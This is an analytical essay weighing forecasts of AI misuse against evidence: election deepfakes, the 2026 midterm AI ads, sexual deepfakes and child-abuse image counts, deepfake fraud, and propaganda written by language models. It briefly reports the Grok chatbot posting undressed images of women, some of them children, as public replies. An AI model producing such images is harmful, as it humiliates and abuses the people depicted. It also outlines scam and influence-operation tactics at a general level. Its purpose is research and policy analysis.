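Only hostile, covert deepfakes match the forecast. Much of the rest was propaganda that didn't depend on fooling anyone. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, said his team had made an image of a candidate look cartoonish so that viewers would know it was AI-made. Those who liked the message didn't care whether the picture was real. In Indonesia, NPR (2024) reported, the Golkar party used a deepfake video of the former dictator Suharto to endorse its candidates. Suharto had died in 2008, and few Indonesians can have thought he was still alive.

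In Taiwan the bigger worry was distortion, which means crowding some stories out of public discussion and making others look more popular than they are. For example, after a mistranslated government alert described a satellite as a missile, a flurry of AI-varied posts was meant to shape how people understood the event. Each post might be true, or just an opinion. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the tactic to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that real users can't get through.

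AI was useful for both purposes mainly because it saved effort. Creators used it to reword one message many times so that neither software nor people would spot a coordinated campaign. It also let them turn text into video and work in languages they didn't speak. Taiwanese fact-checkers had long recognised mainland propaganda by its mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, and AI now corrects many of those mistakes.

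Daepp and colleagues disagree with Simon and Altay, and with Kapoor and Narayanan, about what limits deceptive fakes. Reaching voters didn't seem to be much of an obstacle for a well-funded Indian campaign, which could hire influencers, pay content farms to post its material, or message voters directly on encrypted apps. Creators with reputations to protect seemed to worry more about arrest, defamation suits and losing future work, and an influencer can lose an audience built over years if a single lie is exposed.

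Both accounts can be right, since an anonymous troll has little reputation to lose and often little reach, while a political party has plenty of both. But the interviews are limited, because people who make illegal fakes have good reason not to tell researchers about it, and the team interviewed no creators in Taiwan. So the study is better evidence about why cautious creators hold back than about how many reckless ones there are.

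### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help a politician who has never made one, because once voters know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can say it is fake. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for instance, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at one of Kamala Harris's rallies was made with AI.

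Suppose a voter hears a damaging recording of a politician, who says it is fake. The politician would say that whether or not the recording was real, so the denial proves nothing, and she has to judge by how common she thinks such fakes are. If she thinks one such recording in 100 is fake, she can be 99% sure that this one is real, but if she thinks one in three is fake, she can be only 67% sure. The politician benefits from her doubt even if she has greatly overestimated the number of fakes.

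This mechanism depends on a politician willing to lie and a public that has heard a lot about deepfakes, so loud warnings about them may make the problem worse. Unlike deception with a deepfake, it doesn't require anyone to make a good fake, get it to voters or have them believe it.

In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily says the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss real material as fake, rather than that AI will dupe people. Someone quoted by NPR after the 2024 elections described a more general loss of trust, in which people "just started to give up". These are informed opinions, not measurements. Counting the voters who accepted a false denial is no easier than counting those who believed a false recording, so there is little basis yet for ranking one harm above the other.

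### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Few American campaigns used AI openly in 2024. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024), based on interviews with 23 technology companies and seven campaigns, found only a handful of candidates using it. Campaigns had learned from their own polls that voters were nervous about AI. Three of the companies said that campaigns would buy their products only if the public never found out.

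By the 2026 midterms much of that reluctance had gone. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found 33 ads made or altered with AI by late May, 20 of them launched since the beginning of April (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). The group's September update, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), listed at least 164. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported 220 ads by 11 October and spending of $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cited a total of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter.

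| Count reported in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads from the Republican side | Share of ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | Over 70% |
| November | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

Republican sponsors accounted for an even larger share of the spending, at 88% in October. In September, pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% of the ads and 14% of the spending.

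These figures cover the cost of running the ads but not of making them. Spending on advertising in races for Congress and governor had reached almost $2 billion by late May, so AI ads made up about 1% of that spending.

The totals are undercounts, because federal law doesn't require advertisers to disclose AI and subtle uses are hard to spot. But they may also exaggerate the growth. The Wesleyan Media Project found its first ads through news reports, obvious deepfakes and a search for AI disclaimers, when its staff had only just started checking ads themselves. By September they had checked many more and were also looking for other AI-made visuals. That change probably explains some of the rise in undisclosed ads, since a search for disclaimers can't find ads without them. The 2024 figure has a similar problem, because many campaigns wanted to hide their use of AI.

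A study using another method also found growth, starting before the midterms. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran AI detectors on text and images from the websites, emails and X accounts of American candidates. Their dataset for 2023 to 2025 includes 12,977 candidates. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and campaigns that used it often didn't disclose it. Challengers used more of it than incumbents. Detectors make mistakes, and a website biography drafted by a chatbot is very different from a fake video, but the study covers routine uses that a search of television ads would miss.

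Some of the ads were close to what forecasters had feared. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-made version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. An ad in Maine showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Other ads used AI only for generic images, such as a stock shot of a handshake. So the $187 million includes a lot of spending on ads that deceived nobody about what a candidate had said or done.

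Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes videos in which deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats. A project that tracks pro-Russian bots attributed the videos to Matryoshka, a Russian network that posted them under the logos of real news outlets. Some posts reached 200,000 views within an hour and then abruptly stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg, whose reporting Meduza summarises, found that fake engagement had inflated the view counts.

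A second Russian network, Storm-1516, posted videos on 20 October that baselessly accused Talarico of sexual assault. The timing, two weeks before the vote, fits the forecast well. One post got more than 1.3 million views, so the audience may have been large, but a view count doesn't show how many viewers were real people or how many were Texans who might otherwise have voted for Talarico.

### From use to effect

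Political actors did use deepfakes against their opponents, as forecast. Those who expected this in 2024 were wrong mainly about the timing, by about two years. Many had also pictured an anonymous clip going viral, but the largest known spending came from domestic campaigns and political groups that bought airtime. Reach was no great obstacle for them because they could pay for it, as with any other ad.

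Better technology doesn't fully explain the increase, since both parties could buy the same tools but Republicans did most of the spending. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that AI video had been available for a couple of years and that campaigns are slow to adopt anything that might upset their supporters. In his view, Republicans went first because their leaders had promoted AI and their voters minded it less. The party gap supports his view and suggests that willingness to use the tools mattered at least as much as access to them, although better video probably made the ads more tempting.

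The election results can't show whether the ads changed votes. Talarico won his race despite being one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, as Javaid noted, and Republicans lost heavily nationwide. But he might have won by more without the ads, and Republicans might have lost for other reasons. A candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake ad for his defeat, but his claim is no better evidence that such ads do change votes.

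Researchers could measure a deepfake's effect on voters with a randomised experiment, and could isolate what AI added by showing some voters an ordinary attack ad that makes the same claim. Most campaign advertising changes few votes in a general election, so by default we should expect AI versions to change few as well.

Deepfake ads could even be less effective than ordinary ads. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have been better off using Talarico's real quotes, because voters on both sides distrust AI. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor made the opposite point in the same article. She thinks an ad can affect people emotionally even when they know it is synthetic. If she is right, voters don't always have to believe a fake for it to do harm, so labels won't remove all of the harm.

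### Did preparation prevent the harm?

Raza gives three reasons to doubt that preparation explains why no deepfake decided a major election in 2024. First, people caught the known fakes through fact-checking in Slovakia and through reporting and a subpoena in New Hampshire, without much help from detection software. Second, the major platforms' transparency reports for 2024 don't describe detectors running widely enough to have protected several national elections. Third, nobody has documented fakes that would have caused the predicted catastrophe if detection hadn't suppressed them. Raza puts the burden of proof on those who say such fakes existed.

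The first two replies are strong ones against the idea that detection software saved the elections. (One of Raza's examples doesn't help much. The Suharto video also appears among the fakes that users and journalists identified, but it can't have been hard to identify a video of a man who had been dead for 15 years.)

The third reply requires evidence that successful deterrence wouldn't leave. There may be a record of a fake that a platform removes, but not of someone's decision not to make one for fear of prison. Interviews can reveal such decisions, and some of the Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues met had made them. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI company, stopped making deepfakes for a time after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal. He later added visible watermarks to his work. Other founders, worried about the law, turned down requests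 they considered unethical. Indian fact-checkers also saw less use of one voice-cloning service after it began charging a dollar a month, which tied each user to a payment account.

Deterrence probably prevented some fakes, though more through law and reputation than through the detectors researchers spent years building. It can't be the whole explanation, because it hardly affects anonymous groups or people working from another country. They were free to try in 2024, and there is still no documented case of a fake video deciding an election. Concern for reputation doesn't always hold people back either. In 2026, American candidates put invented words in their opponents' mouths in ads they paid for themselves.

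### Is the harm still to come?

Raza gives more weight to the objection that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. Raza accepts that the 2028 elections may differ from those of 2024, and replies only that a possible future harm doesn't justify neglecting larger present ones, such as sexual deepfakes and scams.

The 2024 record is too short to settle the matter. Even if every major election had a one-in-ten chance of being decided by a deepfake, which would be alarming, five elections in a row would pass without a single case 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). This also assumes that investigators would recognise a decisive fake, and the Slovak case suggests they might not.

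Earlier alarms give more reason for doubt. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people made very similar predictions before the 2020 US election and again in 2023, when Meta released its language model LLaMA. In 1912, fear of retouched photographs led to a US bill to criminalize editing a picture without the subject's consent, but it died in the Senate. These alarms all concerned weaker tools than today's, however, so past failures are only a rough guide.

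The later steps of the chain are a better candidate for the main driver. More realistic video will make fakes easier to believe, but cheapfakes already fool people who want to believe them, and most other voters have a party loyalty that a clip is unlikely to change. Daepp and colleagues found that hostile, hidden fakes mostly appeared in short periods when events were moving fast and reliable news was scarce, such as during a border clash or a media silence before a vote. Better technology doesn't make those periods longer or more frequent.

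The danger is therefore greatest in a close election where party loyalties are weak and voters have few news sources they trust. The reassuring evidence is also thinnest for these elections. Kapoor and Narayanan say their argument about demand may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties can reach voters about equally well. Most experiments on campaign persuasion come from the United States. A forecaster worried about 2028 would do better to look for elections without strong party loyalties or trusted news sources than to track improvements in AI video.

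## Deepfakes used for sexual abuse and fraud

An election deepfake has to persuade many people to change a result. A fake nude of a classmate does harm even if nobody believes it is real, and a fake phone call from the boss has to persuade only the person who makes the payments. Evidence that deepfakes were being used for sexual abuse and fraud was public by 2019.

### What people could see in 2019

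The word "deepfake" comes from "deepfakes", the username of the person who started Reddit's forum for face-swapped pornography on 2 November 2017. Reddit shut the forum down three months later, but the software ended up on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where volunteers kept improving it.

In the summer of 2019 Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that made detection software, tried to count the deepfake videos on the open web. Its report, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), gave a total of 14,678, nearly twice as many as in December 2018. The company classed 96% as pornographic, and every pornographic video it analysed showed women. Vice concluded that political actors might start using deepfakes one day, but that at the time people were using them "to target and harass women".

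To get that figure, the Deeptrace team searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake" and found 802 videos. They found another 13,254 on sites devoted to deepfake pornography, which they located through Google and forum links. Searching YouTube for "deepfake" brings up many videos that only discuss the subject, so the team counted only videos from channels that published little besides deepfakes. These channels and a few smaller video sites yielded about 620 videos that weren't pornographic.

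The method probably overstated the pornographic share. It counted everything on a specialist pornography site but missed a one-off political fake on an ordinary YouTube account. The team also included two sites where some videos may not have involved AI. But pornography would still have made up more than half the total unless the search had missed over 13,000 non-pornographic deepfakes.

The count is much weaker evidence about who the victims were. Ajder and colleagues found that 99% of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment. But they identified people by taking names from web pages and video titles and looking them up in Wikidata, a public database with entries for well-known people but few for anyone else. The team also largely skipped the dark web and the non-English web, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open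 Web*. A search of public websites would also miss fake nudes shared privately, such as those a teenager sends to a few friends.

A better clue about private victims was an app called DeepNude, which Ajder and colleagues described in the same report. It went on sale on 23 June 2019 for $50 a licence and could turn a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. The makers withdrew it within days, after press coverage brought in more visitors than their servers could handle, but copies kept circulating and new websites soon did the same for as little as $1 a photo. Face-swapping software needed a lot of material, which is easy to find for an actress, but DeepNude needed only one picture, so people could use it against anyone with a social media account.

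The first well-known voice fraud also dates from 2019. That March, the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company and wired $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The firm's insurer said the voice was synthetic, but nobody released a recording, so the caller may have been a human impressionist. Fortune (2019) reported that security experts expected more scams of this kind.

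Deeptrace's evidence about politics was weaker. Its two main cases were a video of Gabon's president, which soldiers cited when they attempted a coup, and a sex tape said to show a Malaysian minister. People had called both videos deepfakes, but experts who examined them found no signs of manipulation.

### Why these harms don't need a large audience

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an acquaintance needs an easy tool, a photo, and a few people to share the result with. The victim is humiliated when she learns of it, even if everyone who saw the picture knew it was fake. The face swaps of 2019 were unconvincing. Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum that viewers had to suspend their disbelief, which people watching pornography are happy to do. DeepNude's paid version stamped the word "fake" on its pictures. Danielle Citron, whose article with Bobby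 Chesney had warned about political deepfakes, told Deeptrace that sexual ones can make it hard for victims to "stay online, get or keep a job, and feel safe".

Belief (b) therefore drops out of the formula H = N × r × b × e. Reach (r) still matters, but who sees the picture can matter more than how many people do, since a picture seen by 30 classmates may harm a girl more than one seen by 30,000 strangers.

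Fraud does require the fake to be believed, but often by only one person. The caller uses a cloned voice or face to pose as someone the victim trusts, such as a manager or a grandchild, and gives an urgent reason to pay before the victim can check. In the energy firm's case, one attempt fooled one person, who sent $243,000. An election deepfake usually has to fool thousands of people, because each voter can change only one vote.

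In the best-known case, which is much larger, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup authorised a $25 million transfer in 2024 after a video call in which, as Raza describes it, all the other participants were synthetic. The case shows how much a company can lose when one employee is deceived, but not how often such calls succeed or whether the employee would have paid after an ordinary phone call.

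Investment scammers do advertise to mass audiences, sometimes with fake videos of celebrities. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) lists financial scams among the misuses of AI around that year's elections. But these scammers can profit even if almost everyone ignores them. Suppose a fake advertisement reaches a million people and ten of them lose $145,000 each, about the average in AI-related investment complaints to the FBI in 2025. The scammers make $1.45 million. A political advertisement that won ten votes from a million viewers would almost always be a failure.

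The usual defences against election fakes are also weaker against sexual abuse and fraud. Reporters and rival candidates can examine and rebut a public video, but only the target hears a private scam call. Proving that a nude image is fake also doesn't undo the victim's humiliation.

### Counting abuse images

In August 2024 a scandal broke in South Korea over sexual deepfakes that pupils had made of people they knew. Raza reports that it involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and that the pictures spread mainly through group chats on encrypted messaging apps. Over 80% of the identified suspects were minors, but teenagers may be easier to catch than adults. The number of schools shows how widespread the practice was, but not how many pictures there were or how many people saw them. The victim count may leave out people who never learned of the chats.

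The most widely quoted figures on AI-made images of child abuse come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. Its analysts assessed 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. But IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* also gives figures that show much slower growth:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
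|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |
| AI-made still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down by about a third |
| Videos and images together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up by about a seventh |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |

(The 2024 figures for still images and for the combined total come from subtracting the 2025 figures from a two-year total of 15,036.)

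Several free video models came out in 2025, and IWF analysts say they saw offenders move from still images to video. That would explain why the video count rose sharply while the image count fell. The totals also depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them, so they measure only what the IWF found. AI-made videos were only about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

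But counting items can understate the harm. The IWF placed 65% of the AI-made videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other videos. The AI-made videos also often include real, recognisable victims, according to IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine' adding to 'dangerous' record levels* (2026).

The fall in still images didn't last. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

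Another British count comes from Report Remove, a service that under-18s can use to report nude or sexual images of themselves, so it doesn't depend on where analysts look. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which children believed that someone had faked the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and the count leaves out children who don't know about the images or are too ashamed to report them. Reports may also have risen partly because more children have heard of the service. Still, the count points to the same growth as the IWF's searches.

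The problem became much more public around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photos that other people had posted. Some of the photos showed children. Grok posted many of the altered pictures as public replies, where the women and their followers could see them. The company restricted the feature after regulators in several countries objected. A count of those public replies would leave out the pictures that people made privately in Grok's own app.

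### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its report for 2025 was the first to track AI separately. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints involved AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all reported losses.

| Type of crime | Losses in AI-related complaints | All reported losses | AI-related share |
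|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Employment fraud | Almost $13 million | $363 million | 4% |

The losses for all complaints of each type come from IC3. Business email compromise means posing as an executive or a supplier to get a company to send money, as the callers did with Arup and the energy firm. Arup alone lost nearly as much as Americans reported losing to all AI-related fraud of this type in 2025.

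Investment fraud accounted for about 70% of the AI-related losses. Calls in which a cloned voice begs a relative for emergency money are frightening and easy to picture, but they accounted for just over $5 million, or less than 1%. Investment fraud is slower. In a typical cryptocurrency scam, someone makes contact through an advertisement, text message or dating app, then moves the victim to a private chat with supposed investment experts. The group shows the victim invented profits and encourages larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the group demands made-up taxes and fees. AI can fake a celebrity endorsement or write some of the messages, but the scammers still have to keep the victim's trust long enough to take everything.

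The FBI tagged a complaint as AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI, which must miss a lot of cases. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud while the scams were still running, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed. Those victims are unlikely to have noticed if a chatbot was involved. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore treats the $893 million as "a floor, not a ceiling".

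The figure may well be a lower bound on losses from scams in which criminals used AI, though even that isn't certain. Some victims will have mistaken a human impressionist for AI, or mentioned AI because a swindler had promised them profits from AI trading software. The figure isn't a lower bound on losses *caused* by AI, because some victims would have paid even if the scammers hadn't used it.

Raza cites the FBI in putting losses from synthetic-media fraud in the billions, but the 2025 figures don't support this. The true total could be that high if victims failed to recognise most of the AI involved, but that would be an estimate rather than an FBI count.

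### Does AI only add scale?

One could accept all of these figures and still think AI is a side issue that only adds scale. On this view, the real causes are platforms that let pictures spread, people who coerce and humiliate others, and the old tricks con artists use to rush their victims.

But a large increase in scale can itself be the main driver of a harm. Cruelty and urgency may be necessary for these crimes, but they can't explain a rise unless they have increased too.

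Of the possible drivers of fake sexual images, the tools have changed the most. In 2019, one online service needed 250 photos of a person and two days to make a face-swap video. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that offenders can now build a realistic model of a particular child on an ordinary computer, from as few as 20 to 30 pictures. Schools already had group chats and bullies in 2019, so easier tools are probably the main driver of the rise in fake sexual images since then. This is an inference from timing, because nobody has measured how many South Korean pupils would have made such pictures if the software had been harder to use.

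The Grok episode supports the same conclusion, since X already had the users and the photos before Grok made the photos so easy to edit. But it also suggests that platforms and AI shouldn't be treated as competing explanations. The same company ran the social network and the chatbot, and its decision to connect them gave people the tool and the audience at once.

The coercion argument is stronger for sextortion, which means blackmailing someone by threatening to share sexual images. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* reports that cases sent to Report Remove in 2026 have already passed the total for 2025, and that 95% involved boys. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI-made images that the IWF assessed in 2025. If fake nudes were behind most sextortion, we'd expect the mix of boys and girls to be more similar in the two sets of figures. The FBI also received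 more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025, over three times its total for AI-related complaints of every kind. Some blackmailers could use AI, but it's unlikely to explain most of the problem. The cause of the recent rise is less clear, because coercion is part of every case and could explain the rise only if coercion itself had increased.

For fraud, the FBI's figures allow a rough calculation. Reported losses from all online crime rose 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion. Complaints rose 17%, from the 859,532 given for 2024 in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* to 1,008,597. The average loss per complaint therefore rose by about 7%. Using logarithms, as before:

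change in ln(losses) = change in ln(complaints) + change in ln(loss per complaint)

0.23 ≈ 0.16 + 0.07

About 70% of the rise in losses came from an increase in the number of complaints, so scale explains most of it, assuming victims didn't simply become more willing to report. But AI need not have caused the increase in scale. Losses rose by about $4.3 billion. Even if all of the $893 million was new in 2025 and criminals could have taken none of it without AI, AI would account for only about a fifth of the increase.

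The true AI-related figure would have to be about 2.4 times as high to account for half. An undercount that large is quite possible, since so many victims don't know they're being scammed. The other assumptions are much harder to accept. Criminals were using AI before 2025, so some of these losses weren't new. Business email compromise losses were about $3 billion, and victims linked only 1% of that to AI, so criminals can clearly defraud companies without deepfakes.

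Cryptocurrency scams can also grow without AI. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run many of them from compounds where trafficked people work under duress. In 2025, complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose 48% while losses rose 25%, so the average victim lost about 16% less than the year before. We'd expect this pattern if approaching each victim had become cheaper, but forced labour could lower that cost just as a chatbot could.

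AI is therefore probably the main driver of the growth in fake sexual images, but probably not of the growth in fraud as a whole. The fraud estimate will remain rough until the FBI publishes a second year of AI-related complaints. Even then, reported cases could rise just because more victims have learned to suspect AI.

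## Disinformation written by language models

Deepfake tools let one person make a fake nude in seconds, and a single picture could do serious harm. Many people expected language models to similarly make propaganda almost free to write. The best-known early warning came from OpenAI, which announced its GPT-2 model in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version.

### What OpenAI feared in 2019

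Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, writes that GPT-2 could produce several coherent paragraphs, but longer texts often became gibberish. OpenAI first published a small version with about 120 million parameters (the adjustable connection strengths inside a model). It released larger versions over the following months and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Many academics thought the company was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

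OpenAI's announcement listed four potential malicious uses of such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. All four involve producing material, which would mostly increase N in the formula H = N × r × b × e. The list didn't cover how the material would reach anyone.

In *Import AI 375*, a 2024 issue of his newsletter, Jack Clark looked back on the GPT-2 announcement, which he had worked on at OpenAI. He regretted that the company hadn't run enough experiments to justify each item. It had tested only the first, by comparing synthetic news with real news. Researchers at Cornell also asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's stories, and OpenAI published the scores in November 2019. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version about a quarter of its size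 scored 6.07. These scores were useful evidence of how credible people found the stories once they had been given them.

### Better models and a longer chain

GPT-3 followed in 2020 and produced much better writing. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divided a disinformation writer's job into six tasks and tested the model on each.

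| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Very good, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A story to fit a given headline and worldview | Good, and more consistent after extra training |
| Manipulation | A real news article, rewritten with a different slant | Fairly good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy theories in the style of QAnon | Copied the style easily; effect on followers unknown |
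| Wedging | Messages to divide people by race or religion | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Arguments on two foreign-policy questions | Changed some readers' stated views |

In the persuasion test, the share of people opposed to US sanctions on China doubled among those who read five short messages against them. GPT-3 wrote the messages, but the researchers chose which ones to use. A propagandist would also have to choose messages, and then find readers. Buchanan and colleagues recognised this and recommended that defenders target the fake accounts and other infrastructure that spread disinformation, instead of trying to detect whether a machine wrote it.

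*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by researchers from CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined how language models would change who runs influence operations, how they behave, and what content they put out. The researchers expected cheaper writing to bring in new actors and favour firms that run campaigns for hire. They also expected more varied wording to make campaigns harder to spot, since investigators often catch them by finding the same text on many accounts.

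Their report then set out four stages at which someone could interrupt a campaign: when a developer builds the model, when the propagandist gets access to it, when the content spreads, and when readers form beliefs. The first two affect N, the third r and the fourth b, so only the last factor, e, is missing. This fuller chain was available in January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, but press coverage of AI propaganda tended to stop after the second stage, where a machine can write the article.

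### Clark's verdict after five years

Clark wrote that all the misuses on OpenAI's 2019 list did happen, but mostly with much better models that came out far later. He also thought they had turned out less significant than he and his colleagues expected, "at least so far". By his account, OpenAI roughly predicted the misuses but misjudged their timing and significance.

Clark traced part of the error to the attacker the forecasters had imagined. They had asked themselves "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", but few organisations had OpenAI's skills and money. To use GPT-2, people had to download its files and run them. The misuses became common once products like ChatGPT let anybody type a request, and Clark saw the same pattern in fake images, where abuse rose after simple interfaces appeared.

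Ease of use probably predicts the common misuses better than the rare, serious ones. A well-funded state doesn't need a simple interface, and at least one has since behaved rather like the attacker OpenAI had in mind. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had it edit status reports on what he called "cyber special operations". The reports described dozens of tactics, from mass posting to forging documents, and the use of AI models on the operators' own machines. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the operators apparently went ahead without it. But AI hadn't replaced the labour even in this effort, which relied on at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

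### The argument over GPT-2's release

In 2025 OpenAI suggested that it had been wrong to hold GPT-2 back. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post by the company, described its treatment of the model as "outsized caution" and attributed this to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and first author of the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote on X that nobody had based the decision on expecting a sudden leap. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which is how the company now says AI should be released.

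Brundage has the better case on motive. The 2019 announcement talked about fake news and spam, and neither requires human-level AI.

OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably prevented very little, since no surge of propaganda followed when the company released it after nine months. Clark thinks the delay may even have backfired, because other groups hurried to build and publish similar models to prove OpenAI wrong. The company also could not have kept the technology to itself for long. Clark roughly estimates that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell from $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024.

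But a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never comes. In February 2019 nobody knew how people would use GPT-2, and waiting a few months was a fairly easy way to find out more. Brundage was more worried about the lesson OpenAI might draw. He thought its post set a standard of "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" for holding a model back. The forecast came true late, with stronger models, so its early failure is a poor reason to apply that standard to them.

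### Writing for advertising money

Clark thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably one that OpenAI hadn't listed, the production of "low-grade content in response to economic incentives". By May 2023 NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found 49 sites that published mostly AI-written news with little or no human oversight, and two years later it had found 1,271.

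A content farm makes money from the advertisements beside its articles. If each page view earns half a cent, an article that costs $20 to commission needs 4,000 views to break even, while an AI-written one that costs two cents needs four. (These figures are invented, but the real gap is also enormous.) Cheap text therefore makes it profitable to publish pages that hardly anyone reads. The same fall in cost helps propagandists much less, because they gain almost nothing from four readers.

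This explains how text generators could have flooded parts of the web without helping political persuasion much. It also complicates Clark's emphasis on incentives. Advertising paid for junk websites long before 2019, but the cost of filling them fell afterwards. AI writing was therefore the main driver of their growth, as OpenAI feared, although the company was wrong about who would use it.

NewsGuard's count doesn't show whether Clark was right to rank this use first. It leaves out sites its staff haven't found, some of its growth must come from more thorough searching, and it counts every site equally, however many readers it has. Clark offered his ranking as an impression, without a measure of disruption to support it. The harm to readers from a web full of bad recipes and recycled news is also hard to compare with the harm from a successful lie.

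### A propaganda site before and after AI

Researchers could study what AI did for a real propagandist through DC Weekly, a state-backed site that posed as an American news outlet. It belonged to a Russian operation that researchers now call Storm-1516, which also made the 2026 videos about James Talarico. At first the site mostly copied articles from other outlets. In September 2023 it started using OpenAI's technology to rewrite them with a political slant, and some of the instructions to the model ended up in the published articles.

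*Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares the site's output before and after the switch. After the switch, the site published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed American adults articles from each period and found that the later ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

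Here, a real operation carried out the manipulation task from the CSET report two years later. Output (N) rose and b held steady, as forecasters had predicted. The comparison has no control group, so new staff or more money could have contributed to the rise. The survey also used recruited readers, as the laboratory experiments did.

DC Weekly's best-known success was helping to spread a false story in late 2023 that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought two yachts with American aid. The story started with a YouTube video, not with the site's AI-written articles, and reached a large audience after members of Congress repeated it. The AI-written articles may have helped by making the site look like a working newspaper, but they didn't spread as far as this one story, which politicians wanted to believe.

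### The accounts that do the posting

OpenAI has published reports since May 2024 on people who use its models for covert campaigns. NPR covered the first report, which described operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, said AI had helped the operators write more and translate better but hadn't solved their distribution problem.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, the operators of one Iranian campaign built five websites that posed as progressive or conservative news outlets. They used ChatGPT to write articles for the sites, along with comments in English and Spanish. OpenAI found no sign that people shared the articles on social media.

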